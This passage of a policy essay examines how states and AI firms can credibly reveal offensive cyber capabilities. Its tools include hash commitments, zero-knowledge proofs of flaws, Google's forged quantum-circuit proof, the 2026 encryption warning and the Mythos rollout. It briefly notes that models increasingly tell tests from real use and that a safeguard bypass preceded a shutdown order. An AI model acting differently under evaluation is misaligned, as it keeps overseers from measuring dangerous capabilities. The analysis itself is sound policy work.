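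A gives up less by reporting flaws than it seems to, at least at first. Only 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported had been patched, and a state in that position could keep exploiting the other 88% until they were patched. B should therefore not count a report as a sacrifice until the patch appears. A would also choose which flaws to report, and would presumably start with those somebody else was about to find and leave the ones in B's port software until last.

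A long list of flaws also does not prove that A can exploit them. Carlini and colleagues report that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned the flaws it had found in part of the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times on the same test. A rival that saw only the list of Firefox flaws could not have told the two models apart.

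### A sealed envelope

A hash function is a public procedure that turns any file into a short string of characters, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its hash, or to make two files with the same hash. So A can write down its finding, publish the hash, and keep the file private. When A later releases the file, anyone can run the function on it and check that the hashes match. Cryptographers call this a commitment. B cannot read the finding before A releases it, and A cannot change it without being detected.

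Carlini and colleagues used commitments because more than 99% of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched. They published hashes of reports on browsers, operating systems, a phone's lock screen and other targets, and promised to replace each hash with the report itself within 135 days of telling the software's maker about the flaw.

The file has to be hard to guess. If A committed only to the name of one of the 10,000 components in the crane software, B could hash all 10,000 names in well under a second and see which matched. A long technical description or a random string of characters at the end of the file prevents this.

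On the day A publishes a hash, B learns almost nothing from it. Carlini and colleagues note in a footnote that the hashed files "could be empty". A dishonest sender can also publish hashes of a thousand different guesses and later reveal only the one that came true. Anthropic guards against this with a ledger, which held 7,349 hashes in early November. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company never removes a hash and marks the entries it withdraws, so an outsider can count how many are never revealed.

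The ledger's commitment dates are weaker evidence, because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash was computed or first listed. An outsider can rely only on the day someone else first saw the hash. A state could establish that day by printing its hash in a newspaper or handing it to a foreign embassy.

Commitments work slowly as a deterrent because A must first build a record. A could publish a commitment each time its model found a serious flaw and open it after the flaw was patched. If 190 of the first 200 commitments described a real flaw, B might think the next one 95% likely to describe one too. But A would have the most reason to fake a commitment that it handed over during a crisis with a hint about ports, so B should trust that one less than the record suggests.

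A cryptographic commitment is more useful for claiming credit. State A could give State B's ambassador the hash of a page that names a crane and the minute at which it will stop. If the crane stops as predicted, A reveals the page, and B can no longer blame the failure on bad luck or someone else.

### Proving a fact without showing the evidence

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing why. A game with two balls shows how this can work. Anna has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical. Ben is colour-blind and suspects that they are the same. He shows Anna one in each hand, puts them behind his back, either swaps them or leaves them alone, and holds them out again. Anna then says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of being right twenty times in a row would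 be about one in a million. After twenty correct answers, Ben can be almost certain that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

Software flaws suit this method because a single malicious input is often enough to trigger them, and the prover can keep that input secret even when everyone can read the program. A computer translates the program's run into an enormous set of equations that has a solution only if some input makes the program fail in the stated way. The prover then uses random checks like Ben's to show that it knows a solution.

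Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues (2023) built *Cheesecloth*, a tool that can prove a C, C++ or Rust program has a flaw without revealing how to exploit it. They tested it on flaws in older versions of three real programs. One of the flaws was Heartbleed, which let attackers read passwords and keys from a server's memory.

| Program | Steps until the flaw shows | Time for the proof | Data exchanged |
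|---|---|---|---|
| GRIT, which converts images for the Game Boy Advance | 5,000 | 3 min 40 s | 845 MB |
| FFmpeg, which plays and converts video | 79,000 | 1 h 22 min | 19 GB |
| OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic (Heartbleed) | 1.3 million | 36 h 45 min | 460 GB |

All three flaws were already public, and fixes had long been available to users, so the tests show that the method works on real programs but not that anyone has used it to disclose a secret flaw. The proofs gave away very little. For Heartbleed, the other side learned limits on the number of steps and the length of the malicious request, and what types of instruction carried the leaked data, but not which part of OpenSSL was at fault.

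In the port case, however, A would have to tell B which program the proof was about. B's engineers would then know that the crane software had a fatal flaw and could have a strong model search for it. The proof would hide how the exploit works, but AI has made that easier to rediscover. A would do better to prove that at least one of a hundred programs was vulnerable. Cuéllar and colleagues mention a technique that handles such either-or statements efficiently, but its inventors had tested it on snippets of at most 50 lines.

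B would also have to cooperate, because the protocol in these tests needs both sides online throughout. For Heartbleed, that meant a day and a half on a computer with 128 processor cores. Even then, B would know only that a flaw existed in a copy of the software running in a simulated environment. It would not know whether A could reach the real cranes or what would happen to them if it did.

### Google's hidden circuits

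Google used a zero-knowledge proof in practice in March 2026, after its researchers found a way for a future quantum computer to break elliptic curve cryptography with fewer qubits, the basic hardware units. This cryptography protects Bitcoin, much web traffic and many software updates. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* that a machine with fewer than half a million physical qubits could break it in minutes. Nobody has built such a machine, but the estimate is nearly 20 times lower than earlier ones.

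Google's team had published attacks like this in full before. This time it withheld the circuits, the exact sequences of quantum operations, because it thought progress in hardware had made the details dangerous. But it also worried that an unsupported claim could itself damage confidence in cryptocurrencies. According to Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Google consulted the US government and published a proof in place of the circuits.

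In the proof, Google claims to have a circuit of a given size that correctly performs, on most inputs, the step of the attack that needs the most computation. To produce the proof, the researchers wrote a program that takes the secret circuit, counts its operations and tests it on 9,024 random inputs. The program derives those inputs from the circuit, so Google could not pick easy ones. A circuit that failed on one input in a hundred would have practically no chance of passing them all. Cryptographic software then produced a short certificate showing that the program had run and that the circuit had passed. Google also published the circuit's hash, which ties the certificate to one circuit. Babbush and colleagues acknowledge that the claim reveals two facts about their method, both of which experts would have assumed anyway.

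Two weeks later, the security company Trail of Bits published a forged proof that Google's original checker accepted as genuine. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the company's researcher exploited mistakes in Google's testing program to certify a circuit that appeared to beat Google's on every measure. The forged circuit supposedly needed none of the most resource-intensive operations, which revealed that it was fake, but the same method would have worked with a believable number. Google has since repaired the program, and the forgery does not affect its scientific claims.

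Trail of Bits concludes that such proofs move trust from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and proof software. This is a particular worry for states because A would be trying to prove that it is very good at finding software flaws, and a state with that skill is best placed to find a hidden mistake in the checking program. It could then forge a certificate that B might accept. Google published its testing program, so outsiders could find the mistakes within weeks, and B should insist that the checking program is published too.

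The secret lasted about two months. On 1 June, Craig Gidney, who co-wrote the Google paper, reported in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) that André Schrottenloher, a researcher in Rennes, had built circuits that needed similar resources. Gidney had expected something like this, because four months before the announcement his team had published a technique that revealed the main idea.

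Gidney now thinks researchers should publish openly, and he would not have expected the secret to last even without the earlier paper. Announcing a hidden solution draws people to the problem and lets them know that a solution exists, which is sometimes the hardest part to establish. It also shows anyone willing to use force whose secrets to extract. A single case can't settle how long such secrets last, and this one was unusually likely to leak. Still, a state would face all three problems, and spies would be keener to find its experts than Google's. It could avoid much of the attention by giving the proof to B in private.

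If A can break a cipher on today's computers, it can prove this more simply. B creates a new key, encrypts a page of random text with it and sends A the result. If A sends back the original page, B knows that A can break the cipher but has learned nothing about the method except how long it took. Hiding the method keeps B from copying it, but A would still lose most of what it stood to lose, because B would stop using the cipher once it knew the cipher could be broken.

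### The encryption warning of December 2026

In a real case of this kind in December 2026, the governments involved offered no technical proof. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the office of the White House's national cyber director, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said in a joint statement that AI companies had told the government about new findings that affected "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings from frontier AI*, reported that the companies gave the warnings privately.

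The joint statement added that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". In a separate statement the same day, the NSA called them a significant threat and urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption, which should withstand quantum computers. Neither statement identified the systems or the discoverers, or explained the impact, according to a Reuters report in The Korea Herald, *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (2026).

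Britain went slightly further on Thursday, when Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the cyber agency NCSC, told journalists that the discovery was "new" and "valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers.

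#### What a rival could work out

A foreign intelligence service would have learned that at least one encryption system in current use was weaker than the public believed, and that American companies had probably discovered this using AI. It would also have learned that Washington and London knew. Whitehouse said he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the weakness, which would remain "the domain of national security". This suggests that exploiting it takes a state's resources.

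The NSA's guidance gave further hints, though a rival could easily read too much into them. The agency told operators to find and remove several encryption methods, some of which secure websites, sign software and protect cryptocurrencies. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, note that the NSA did not call these methods broken, and that the government had not approved any of them for its most sensitive systems. The NSA also accepted a larger version of the older RSA method as a stopgap and left the new post-quantum standards unchanged.

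A rival might conclude that the weak system was on the removal list, but the list could equally be old advice that the NSA had wanted to enforce for years. By naming several methods, the NSA made it harder to pick out the one that mattered. A could do the same by proving that one of a hundred programs was vulnerable.

Even so, Gidney's point about known solutions applies. Any government with good mathematicians and a strong model now has a reason to search and a short list of places to start. It also has a reason to move its own secrets to new encryption and to wonder how long the NSA had been reading the old kind, which the statements did not reveal.

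#### Why people could believe it

The American agencies had a motive to exaggerate, and a vague, frightening warning would have suited both them and Whitehouse. For years the agencies had wanted organisations to change their encryption, and in June President Trump had ordered agencies to move their most important systems by 2030 and 2031. Whitehouse used the discovery to insist that Britain's deadlines "aren't optional".

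Three things weigh against a bluff. The NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, so its own work gets harder when foreigners follow its public advice to strengthen encryption. Officials who wanted to cause alarm would be unlikely to have said on the same day that there was no immediate threat. The claim was also plausible, because Anthropic had already reported that its model Claude could find mathematical flaws in cryptographic algorithms, not just mistakes in the code that implements them.

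Outside support also helped, but some of it was weaker than it looked. Whitehouse publicly called the discovery "new" and "valid", and he would find it embarrassing to retract that. But the NCSC had heard of the discovery from the Americans, so his confirmation is weaker evidence than a second, independent discovery would be. *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were among the companies that said they "strongly support" the government's guidance. That guidance was advice to upgrade, so supporting it did not confirm the unnamed discovery. On balance, there is good evidence that the agencies had something real, but poor evidence of how serious it was.

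The agencies could have added a hash of the technical finding and promised to publish the finding when the upgrades were complete. Rivals would have learned nothing from the hash, and anyone could have checked the claim later. A zero-knowledge proof would have been a worse choice, because the agencies would have had to name the weak system in the statement being proved.

#### Why the messages confused people

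The two American statements on the NSA's website are compatible, but Reuters could not reconcile them, and *Confused by warnings?* (Kobie, 2026) told readers that the agencies could not agree on whether AI threatened encryption. The NSA said that adversaries were already collecting encrypted messages to read once they had the means. If a method of reading them becomes practical in 2031, a military plan from 2026 that has to stay secret for twenty years is already at risk, but a shopping order is not. So the threat can be significant for the people who run classified networks without being immediate or widespread for everyone else. The agencies published both statements to the general public without explaining how they fit together.

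The timing made matters worse, because on Monday 30 November Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the kind of mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. Readers who connected the two announcements could easily conclude that the government was urging them to adopt the encryption that AI had just weakened. The joint statement added to the confusion by describing the new threat as coming "alongside the existing concerns about quantum computing", which left it unclear whether an attacker would need a quantum computer.

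The agencies named no algorithm, so other people filled in the details. According to Tangermann's headline, AI laboratories had "broken major encryption protocols", but neither statement said so. The NSA, its partner agency and the White House did not answer Reuters' repeated requests for comment. Whitehouse gave the simplest correction from London a day later, saying that the discovery was "not in the same ballpark" as the research Anthropic had published on Monday.

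## When a company reveals the capability before its government does

In the December warning about encryption, AI companies told the American government what they had found and let it decide what to tell the public. With Mythos Preview, the company revealed the capability publicly before the government did.

When American contractors built stealth aircraft in the 1980s, the Pentagon paid for the work, was the only customer, and decided what to reveal to the Soviet Union. A frontier AI company, by contrast, raises most of its own money, designs many of its own tests, and sells the resulting model to banks and programmers. It also has its own reasons to publicise a breakthrough, such as attracting customers, showing investors progress, and warning the makers of vulnerable software.

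Suppose A's government plans to keep quiet about its best model until B prepares the blockade. A company in A can end that plan at any time by publishing a blog post about the model. If the company also reports several thousand flaws for repair, A's intelligence service may lose exploits that rely on some of them, possibly without the company ever knowing.

### From the leak to Project Glasswing

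Anthropic's first disclosure of Mythos was an accident. On 26 March 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that it had found a draft blog post in a publicly searchable store of Anthropic's files. In the draft, Anthropic named the model and said it believed the model posed unprecedented cybersecurity risks. Anthropic confirmed it was testing the model with early customers and called it "a step change". Nolan (2026) traced the leak to the system Anthropic uses to publish its website, which had exposed nearly 3,000 files.

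The official announcement came twelve days later, on 7 April. Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. Instead, it offered the model to Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that would use it to find and fix flaws in important software. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* counts 11 founding partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, and about 40 other organisations. Anthropic promised them $100 million in usage credits, gave $4 million to open-source security groups, and promised to report its recommendations within 90 days.

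Most of the partners seem to have made ordinary business software. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), notes that the programme appeared to leave out the major manufacturers of industrial control equipment, such as Siemens. Port operators would therefore have got little direct help from Glasswing, though anyone reading the announcement could see that port systems might soon be in danger.

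Just Security reports that at least one group gained access to Mythos without permission through one of Anthropic's vendors.

OpenAI was not among the partners. On 14 April it expanded its own programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which it had run since February. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) reports that a week later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's presentation "fear-based marketing" in a podcast interview.

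Altman had a motive to play down a competitor's success, but the charge is partly right. A company that calls its model too dangerous to sell is also saying that the model is very good. Withholding Mythos did not prove much in itself, because a company that was bluffing about a weak model would have given up less income by withholding it. The credits would also have cost a bluffing company less, since partners would hardly use them if the model found nothing.

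The announcement was good marketing and mostly true. Its claim was believable because others could check the evidence. Partners could see whether the flaws were real, and the British tests supported the claim within days.

The announcement was a poorer guide to how far ahead Anthropic was. Goldstein's *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations soon afterward, repeated a report that OpenAI was about six months behind. OpenAI matched Mythos Preview within weeks. It could hardly have developed a comparable model that quickly, so it must already have been close at the time of the announcement.

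### Why a warning can speed up a rival

Haotian Ding, of Renmin University of China, has modelled what happens when defenders and a competitor both hear the same warning. The model has two laboratories, a sender and its rival. The sender has tested its own system and privately knows whether it has evidence of a dangerous capability and whether its research is advanced. "Advanced" means that it has reached a milestone from which the rival could still catch up. Dangerous findings are more common at advanced laboratories, but they also occur at others.

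A sender with evidence of a hazard can publish a warning or stay silent. It cannot fake the evidence, so a warning proves that the hazard is real without directly revealing how advanced the sender is. Publishing takes varying amounts of money and effort, for instance to check the finding and remove details that would help attackers. Defenders respond to a warning by taking precautions such as patching.

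The rival then decides whether to keep to its planned pace or speed up, perhaps by bringing forward a training run. If it has received a warning, it knows that the hazard is real, so speeding up is riskier, since an accident would harm both laboratories. But it also knows that the sender is more likely to be advanced, which makes catching up more valuable.

The numbers in this example are invented. Among laboratories with evidence of a hazard, 60% are advanced. If the rival speeds up, an advanced sender loses 4 and any other sender loses 2, since it has less of a lead to protect. Publishing reduces the sender's payoff by an amount equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. Catching up gives the rival 10 if the sender is advanced and nothing otherwise. Speeding up reduces the rival's payoff by 2, and by another 3 for the extra risk once it knows of the hazard. A rival that knows of the hazard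 therefore gains by speeding up only if it thinks the sender is more than 50% likely to be advanced.

Let a laboratory's reward for warning be 4. If the rival never reacted to warnings, advanced and less advanced laboratories would both warn whenever they lost less than 4 by publishing. Then 60% of warnings would come from advanced laboratories, and the rival would want to speed up. If it always sped up, an advanced laboratory would gain 4 from warning and lose 4 from the rival's reaction, so it would stay silent. Every warning would then come from a less advanced laboratory, and the rival would have no reason to speed up.

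The model's equilibrium lies between these extremes. The rival speeds up after half of all warnings, so an advanced sender expects to lose 2 from warning. It warns only if publishing costs less than 2, which happens 20% of the time. Other senders expect to lose 1 and warn 30% of the time. Of 100 laboratories with evidence, 12 of the 60 advanced ones and 12 of the 40 others warn. The rival therefore thinks a warning is equally likely to come from either kind and has no reason to change its behaviour.

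More advanced developers stay silent more often because they have more to lose if a rival speeds up. A rival that understands this infers less progress from a warning than it otherwise would, even though it fully believes the hazard is real.

Ding's formula for the reward at which the rival would always speed up is

b† = K_H + (1 − q) × u × (K_H − K_L) ÷ (q − u)

where K_H and K_L are the losses of advanced and other senders, q is the share of advanced laboratories among those with evidence, and u is the belief at which speeding up starts to pay. Here b† is 8. Below that level, the chance that the rival speeds up after a warning is the reward divided by b†, so a reward of 2 gives 25% and a reward of 4 gives 50%.

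| | Reward of 2 | Reward of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that warn | 10% | 20% |
| Other laboratories that warn | 15% | 30% |
| Warnings per 100 laboratories with evidence | 12 | 24 |
| Rival's belief that the sender is advanced | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that the rival speeds up after a warning | 25% | 50% |
| Times the rival speeds up, per 100 laboratories | 3 | 12 |

Doubling the reward doubles the number of warnings, and the rival speeds up four times as often. If the rival had kept reacting to only a quarter of warnings, the higher reward would have drawn in enough advanced laboratories to raise its belief that a warning came from such a laboratory to 56%. Instead, the rival reacts to a larger share of warnings, which deters just enough advanced laboratories to keep the belief at 50%. An official who checked only whether the warnings were true and what kind of laboratory sent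 them would see nothing wrong.

Ding also asks whether the warnings make an accident less likely. In his illustration, a warning cuts the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points and a rival that hurries adds 4. Each warning then reduces the risk by an average of 2 points if the reward is 2, but by only 1 point if the reward is 4. Doubling the reward doubles the number of warnings but halves the benefit of each, so the total reduction in risk stays the same. The best reward is 3, and above 6 the warnings increase the risk.

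Ding shows that voluntary warnings must reduce risk if the sender benefits only from accidents becoming less likely. A laboratory that gives something up to publish, and accepts that its rival may hurry, must expect the resulting precautions to reduce the danger more than the rival's haste increases it. This guarantee disappears when the sender has other rewards, and Ding counts publicity as one. So Altman's charge matters even if everything Anthropic said was true. The more a company gains from looking impressive, the less we can infer from its willingness to warn about whether the warning makes the world safer.

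A confidential channel to defenders helps in the model. Suppose, in the same example, that a report the rival can't see is worth 3.6 to the sender, slightly less than the 4 for a public one because it reaches fewer defenders. With this channel, about 30% of the advanced laboratories that report do so privately, the rival speeds up after only 10% of public warnings, and the number of reports rises from 24 to about 37.

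There is little evidence that real competitors behave like this. Ding says public records cannot establish whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. Anthropic also published benchmark results with its warning, so competitors could learn about its progress directly, which the model rules out. A better example comes from mathematics, where OpenAI says it started work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid motion, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

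### If the senders were states

Some of Ding's assumptions fit states fairly well. A state with a large lead in cyber operations has more to lose than others if its rival hurries. The prediction that the strongest senders are often silent is also consistent with disclosure theory on costly proof.

The assumption that nobody can fake a warning fits less well. A government can prove that the danger is real by reporting flaws to software makers, but the agencies that warned about encryption offered no evidence. If B suspects that A is inventing a hazard, A's warning is closer to cheap talk.

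A harder problem is that Ding's sender never benefits when its rival thinks it is advanced, whereas a state trying to deter a blockade does. Suppose looking strong is worth an extra 2 to an advanced state and nothing to a weak one. Even if B always sped up after a warning, an advanced state would be just as willing to warn as a weak one. Advanced states would then send 60% of warnings, which is enough for B to speed up every time. Warnings meant to deter are therefore more likely to start a race than warnings meant only to get software patched.

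The assumption that an accident would hurt both sides is also doubtful. If criminals get hold of a dangerous model, A and B both suffer, so each has a reason to be careful. But if A uses the model against B, only B suffers, and news of the hazard gives B no reason to slow down. Without the extra 3 that the hazard adds to the penalty for hurrying, B would need to be only 20% sure that A was advanced before speeding up. With a reward of 4, it would speed up after 91% of warnings instead of 50%.

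However, Ding assumes that the rival has room to speed up, which B's laboratories may not have. The model also requires that the rival can still catch up. Ding notes that an insurmountable lead would discourage a rival company from investing. A state facing such a lead might instead consider the preventive war that Patell and Guest worry about.

When a company sends the warning, its government bears losses that the company does not count. If B speeds up, the company may lose some future customers, while A's government faces a better-armed rival for years. Suppose the company loses 4 and the government 10. The company will publish many warnings that the government would prefer to keep private, even if both act sensibly in their own interests. The government therefore has a reason to want to hear about the capability before the company publishes a warning.

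### Getting the government in first

The American government moved in this direction on 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. According to the Al Habtoor Research Centre, Vice President JD Vance had told the heads of AI companies that models like Mythos could let attackers cripple small banks, hospitals and water plants faster than local governments could respond.

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs the security agencies to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and to choose those partners together with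 the government. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licences. It also sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches, which should make each warning more useful to defenders.

An earlier draft proposed 90 days. The Washington Times (2026) reported that companies feared a period that long would delay their products or stop them from sharing models with allied countries that do their own safety tests.

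Thirty days gives officials time to repair some of their own networks, warn allies, and perhaps ask the company to leave a detail out of its announcement. But the company can still announce whatever it likes afterwards, whereas in Ding's model a confidential report replaces a public warning.

The White House completed the detailed framework in August but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. During the review period, the company must limit its employees' access and keep detailed logs. Open models are exempt, so the framework would give Washington no advance notice of the models that spread most easily. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, which leaves less time to act on the results. The Information's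 *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration later declined to produce key documents about the framework, despite a September agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them.

Because the benchmark is classified, the NSA cannot certify a model to outsiders. B never sees the score, so it has only the company's word and whatever other testers publish. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) sees a problem even for Americans, because the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges who meets it. It proposes adding federally funded research centres as independent assessors. B may still be able to guess from a delay, such as a new model arriving a month late, that the NSA is looking at the model.

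The government also has agreements with companies through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes these as voluntary pre-release evaluations focused on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, 2026) reported new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May. By late June the White House was urging Meta to join, according to *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026). A civilian evaluator could publish some of its results, as the British institute does, which would make it more useful than the NSA to a government that wanted to prove a capability to others.

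Restricting access is a blunter tool. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) explains that Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at scale, so the order amounted to a worldwide shutdown. Two weeks later, under pressure from the administration, OpenAI initially released its new GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted customers. OpenAI said it did not think such a process should become the long-term default, RANE (2026) reported.

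These cases explain why the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only. The export order did not depend on the framework, but any company deciding whether to volunteer would have had the order in mind.

Taking a model off the market is also a signal, and in June it was a confusing one. According to the newsletter ChinaTalk, a method of bypassing the model's safeguards and a phone call from Amazon's chief executive apparently prompted the order. The Council on Foreign Relations mentions claims that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without permission, and that the administration was continuing an old quarrel with Anthropic. A rival state might reasonably have concluded either that Washington had found something alarming in the model or that it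 had found nothing.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that month that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors found unacceptable risks, with protection against arbitrary decisions. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein described the June letter as "standardless". Published standards would also improve signalling, because outsiders could tell what a restriction meant.

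### Is the company an arm of the state?

Foreign analysts sometimes treat a company's achievement as its government's. The usual example is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and later, as Lawfare recounts, the world champion Ke Jie in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. Xiao (2025), quoted by Patell and Guest, found that Chinese military researchers "viewed private firms' capabilities as an extension of state capabilities". Researchers seeking funding for their own programmes have a reason to describe a foreign company this way, and AlphaGo could only play a board game. But if officers drew that conclusion from AlphaGo, they are unlikely to worry less about a model that breaks into networks.

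Americans reason similarly about China. *Red Lines* (2026), a report on Chinese AI, says that the Communist Party "collapses the boundaries between state, military, and private sector".

Good reasons support this reading. Patell and Guest point out that a government can buy strategic capabilities from companies that remain independent, and that the Pentagon has already awarded AI contracts worth up to $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Ties between these companies and the government may also grow closer.

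The events of 2026 are evidence against the view that Washington was speaking through Anthropic. The company had tried to limit how the military could use its models. In March the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk", and the president told federal agencies to stop using its technology. So Anthropic was in open conflict with the department that would have wanted credit for the threat when it announced Mythos in April. The administration then reportedly opposed Anthropic's plan to admit another 70 organisations to Glasswing, and in June it shut the newer models down. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* described the shutdown mainly as an attempt to hurt a company the administration disliked. Altman's mockery also doesn't look like part of a national campaign to impress China.

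Despite the quarrel, the government still had access to Mythos. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reported that the NSA and other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic while the Pentagon was removing it. Just Security says that CAISI and several other agencies were getting around the ban to test the model's defensive uses. The June order also showed that Washington could decide who was denied access to the models, whatever the company wanted.

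When a company in state A announces an offensive cyber capability, the announcement is a much better guide to A's capability than to its government's intentions. State B would be prudent to assume that A's intelligence service can use the company's model, even if the service and the company are in court against each other. B would still have to account for what the model does not supply, such as existing access to the networks of B's ports. But B would be wrong to treat the announcement as a threat from A's government, which may not have known the date in advance.

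A's government will find it hard to convince B that the company acted alone, because it could make the same claim if it were false. Evidence of a real dispute, such as a lawsuit or a cancelled contract, is more convincing because it harms both the government and the company.

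## How rivals should read what they see

In the port case, B's analysts might learn within a month that a company in A has a model that breaks into networks, that somebody has leaked one of A's old exploits, and that an intruder has been reading the port director's email. None of this proves that A could shut the ports during a blockade. For each item, the analysts have to ask how likely they would be to see it if A had that capability, and how likely if A did not.

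### Updating an estimate

Suppose state B thinks there is a 30% chance that state A has the capability. B believes that half of the states with the capability announce it, and that 20% of states without it make the same announcement as a bluff. Out of 100 states in A's position, 30 are capable, and 15 of those announce it. Of the other 70, 14 bluff. So 15 of the 29 announcements are true, and B should raise its estimate to about 52% when A makes one.

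If A announces the capability only after a neutral certifier has tested it, perhaps 2% of states without the capability could get the same claim certified. There would then be 1.4 bluffs for every 15 true announcements, and B's estimate should rise to 91%.

If A says nothing, B should lower its estimate of the chance that A is capable. Fifteen capable states and 56 states without the capability stay silent, so that chance is 21%. The drop is small because half of capable states say nothing, and the most advanced AI developers may have more reason than others to stay silent.

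The table repeats the calculations for officials in B who start from different estimates. The last column assumes that A could have made the announcement that 20% of bluffers make.

| Starting estimate | After an announcement that 20% of bluffers make | After one that 2% of bluffers can pass off | After silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22% | 74% | 6% |
| 30% | 52% | 91% | 21% |
| 60% | 79% | 97% | 48% |

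The most and least sceptical officials in B's government start 50 points apart. The announcement that is easy to fake widens the gap to 57 points, so a vague boast by A could deepen an argument among them. The one that is hard to fake narrows the gap to 23 points.

B can also go wrong by counting the same evidence twice. If a minister in A makes the easy announcement and a newspaper then reports that A has the capability, B might treat these as two separate signals and raise its estimate to 73%. But if the newspaper's only source was the minister, the estimate should stay at 52%.

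Nobody keeps a register of past bluffs, so the 20% and the 2% are judgements. Analysts can still check that their reasoning is consistent. In the example, 29 states in 100 announce and 71 do not, and B's average estimate across all 100 is 30%, the same as its starting estimate. An official who would treat both an announcement and silence from A as signs of strength has made a mistake.

### How each kind of evidence misleads

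Test results give B the clearest numbers, but they overstate what a model can do in a real attack if the test range has no defenders. They can also understate it, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

A test also can't measure ability beyond its hardest task. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the British Zero Energy range in all twelve runs. A model with a 78% success rate would have only about a one in twenty chance of doing that, so B can be fairly confident that the true rate is higher. But B can't tell from this result how much harder a network the model could have taken over. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, an essay on what outsiders can know about attackers' use of AI, points out that test designers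 struggle to build harder tests quickly enough, and that governments and companies may choose not to publish their results.

Incident reports come from real attacks on real defenders, but investigators can only work from what the attacker left behind. They may find code that calls a language model, or commands arriving faster than anyone could type. An attacker can hide or fake these traces. Most victims say nothing in public, and the essay cites a US Justice Department finding that only 15% of cybercrime is reported to the police.

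The best records of AI-enabled attacks are AI companies' logs, which show exactly what a customer asked a model to do. They don't cover attackers who run open-weight models on their own machines, or governments that use their own models. A rival can therefore learn most from the logs about attackers who are careless or have no better option. According to the essay, defenders will probably collect more data as AI attacks become common, while the most advanced attacks become harder to detect.

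B should therefore be careful about inferring trends in A's activity from the number of operations it detects. Suppose A's intelligence service carries out 40 operations against B this year and B detects ten. Next year, with better models, A carries out 80 and B detects eight. B's annual report will show a decline even though A's activity has doubled.

A patch can reveal that a state knew about a flaw. In February 2017 Microsoft cancelled its monthly security update, and in March it fixed several serious Windows flaws without saying who had reported them. A month later, somebody published NSA exploits for those flaws. The Washington Post then reported that the NSA had warned Microsoft. An attentive rival could have guessed in March that an important agency had just given up a capability. That guess would be much harder today, because a fix made at the NSA's request would be one of hundreds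 in a monthly update, many of them for flaws that AI found. A patch is also evidence only of what a state has given up, so a rival can't use it to judge what the state has kept.

Leaked tools are usually genuine, since experts can run them, but they may be years old, and the leaker chose which ones to publish. A private message from A's diplomats reaches the right people, but diplomats choose deniable words, so listeners may infer more or less than the diplomats meant.

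### Spying that looks like preparation

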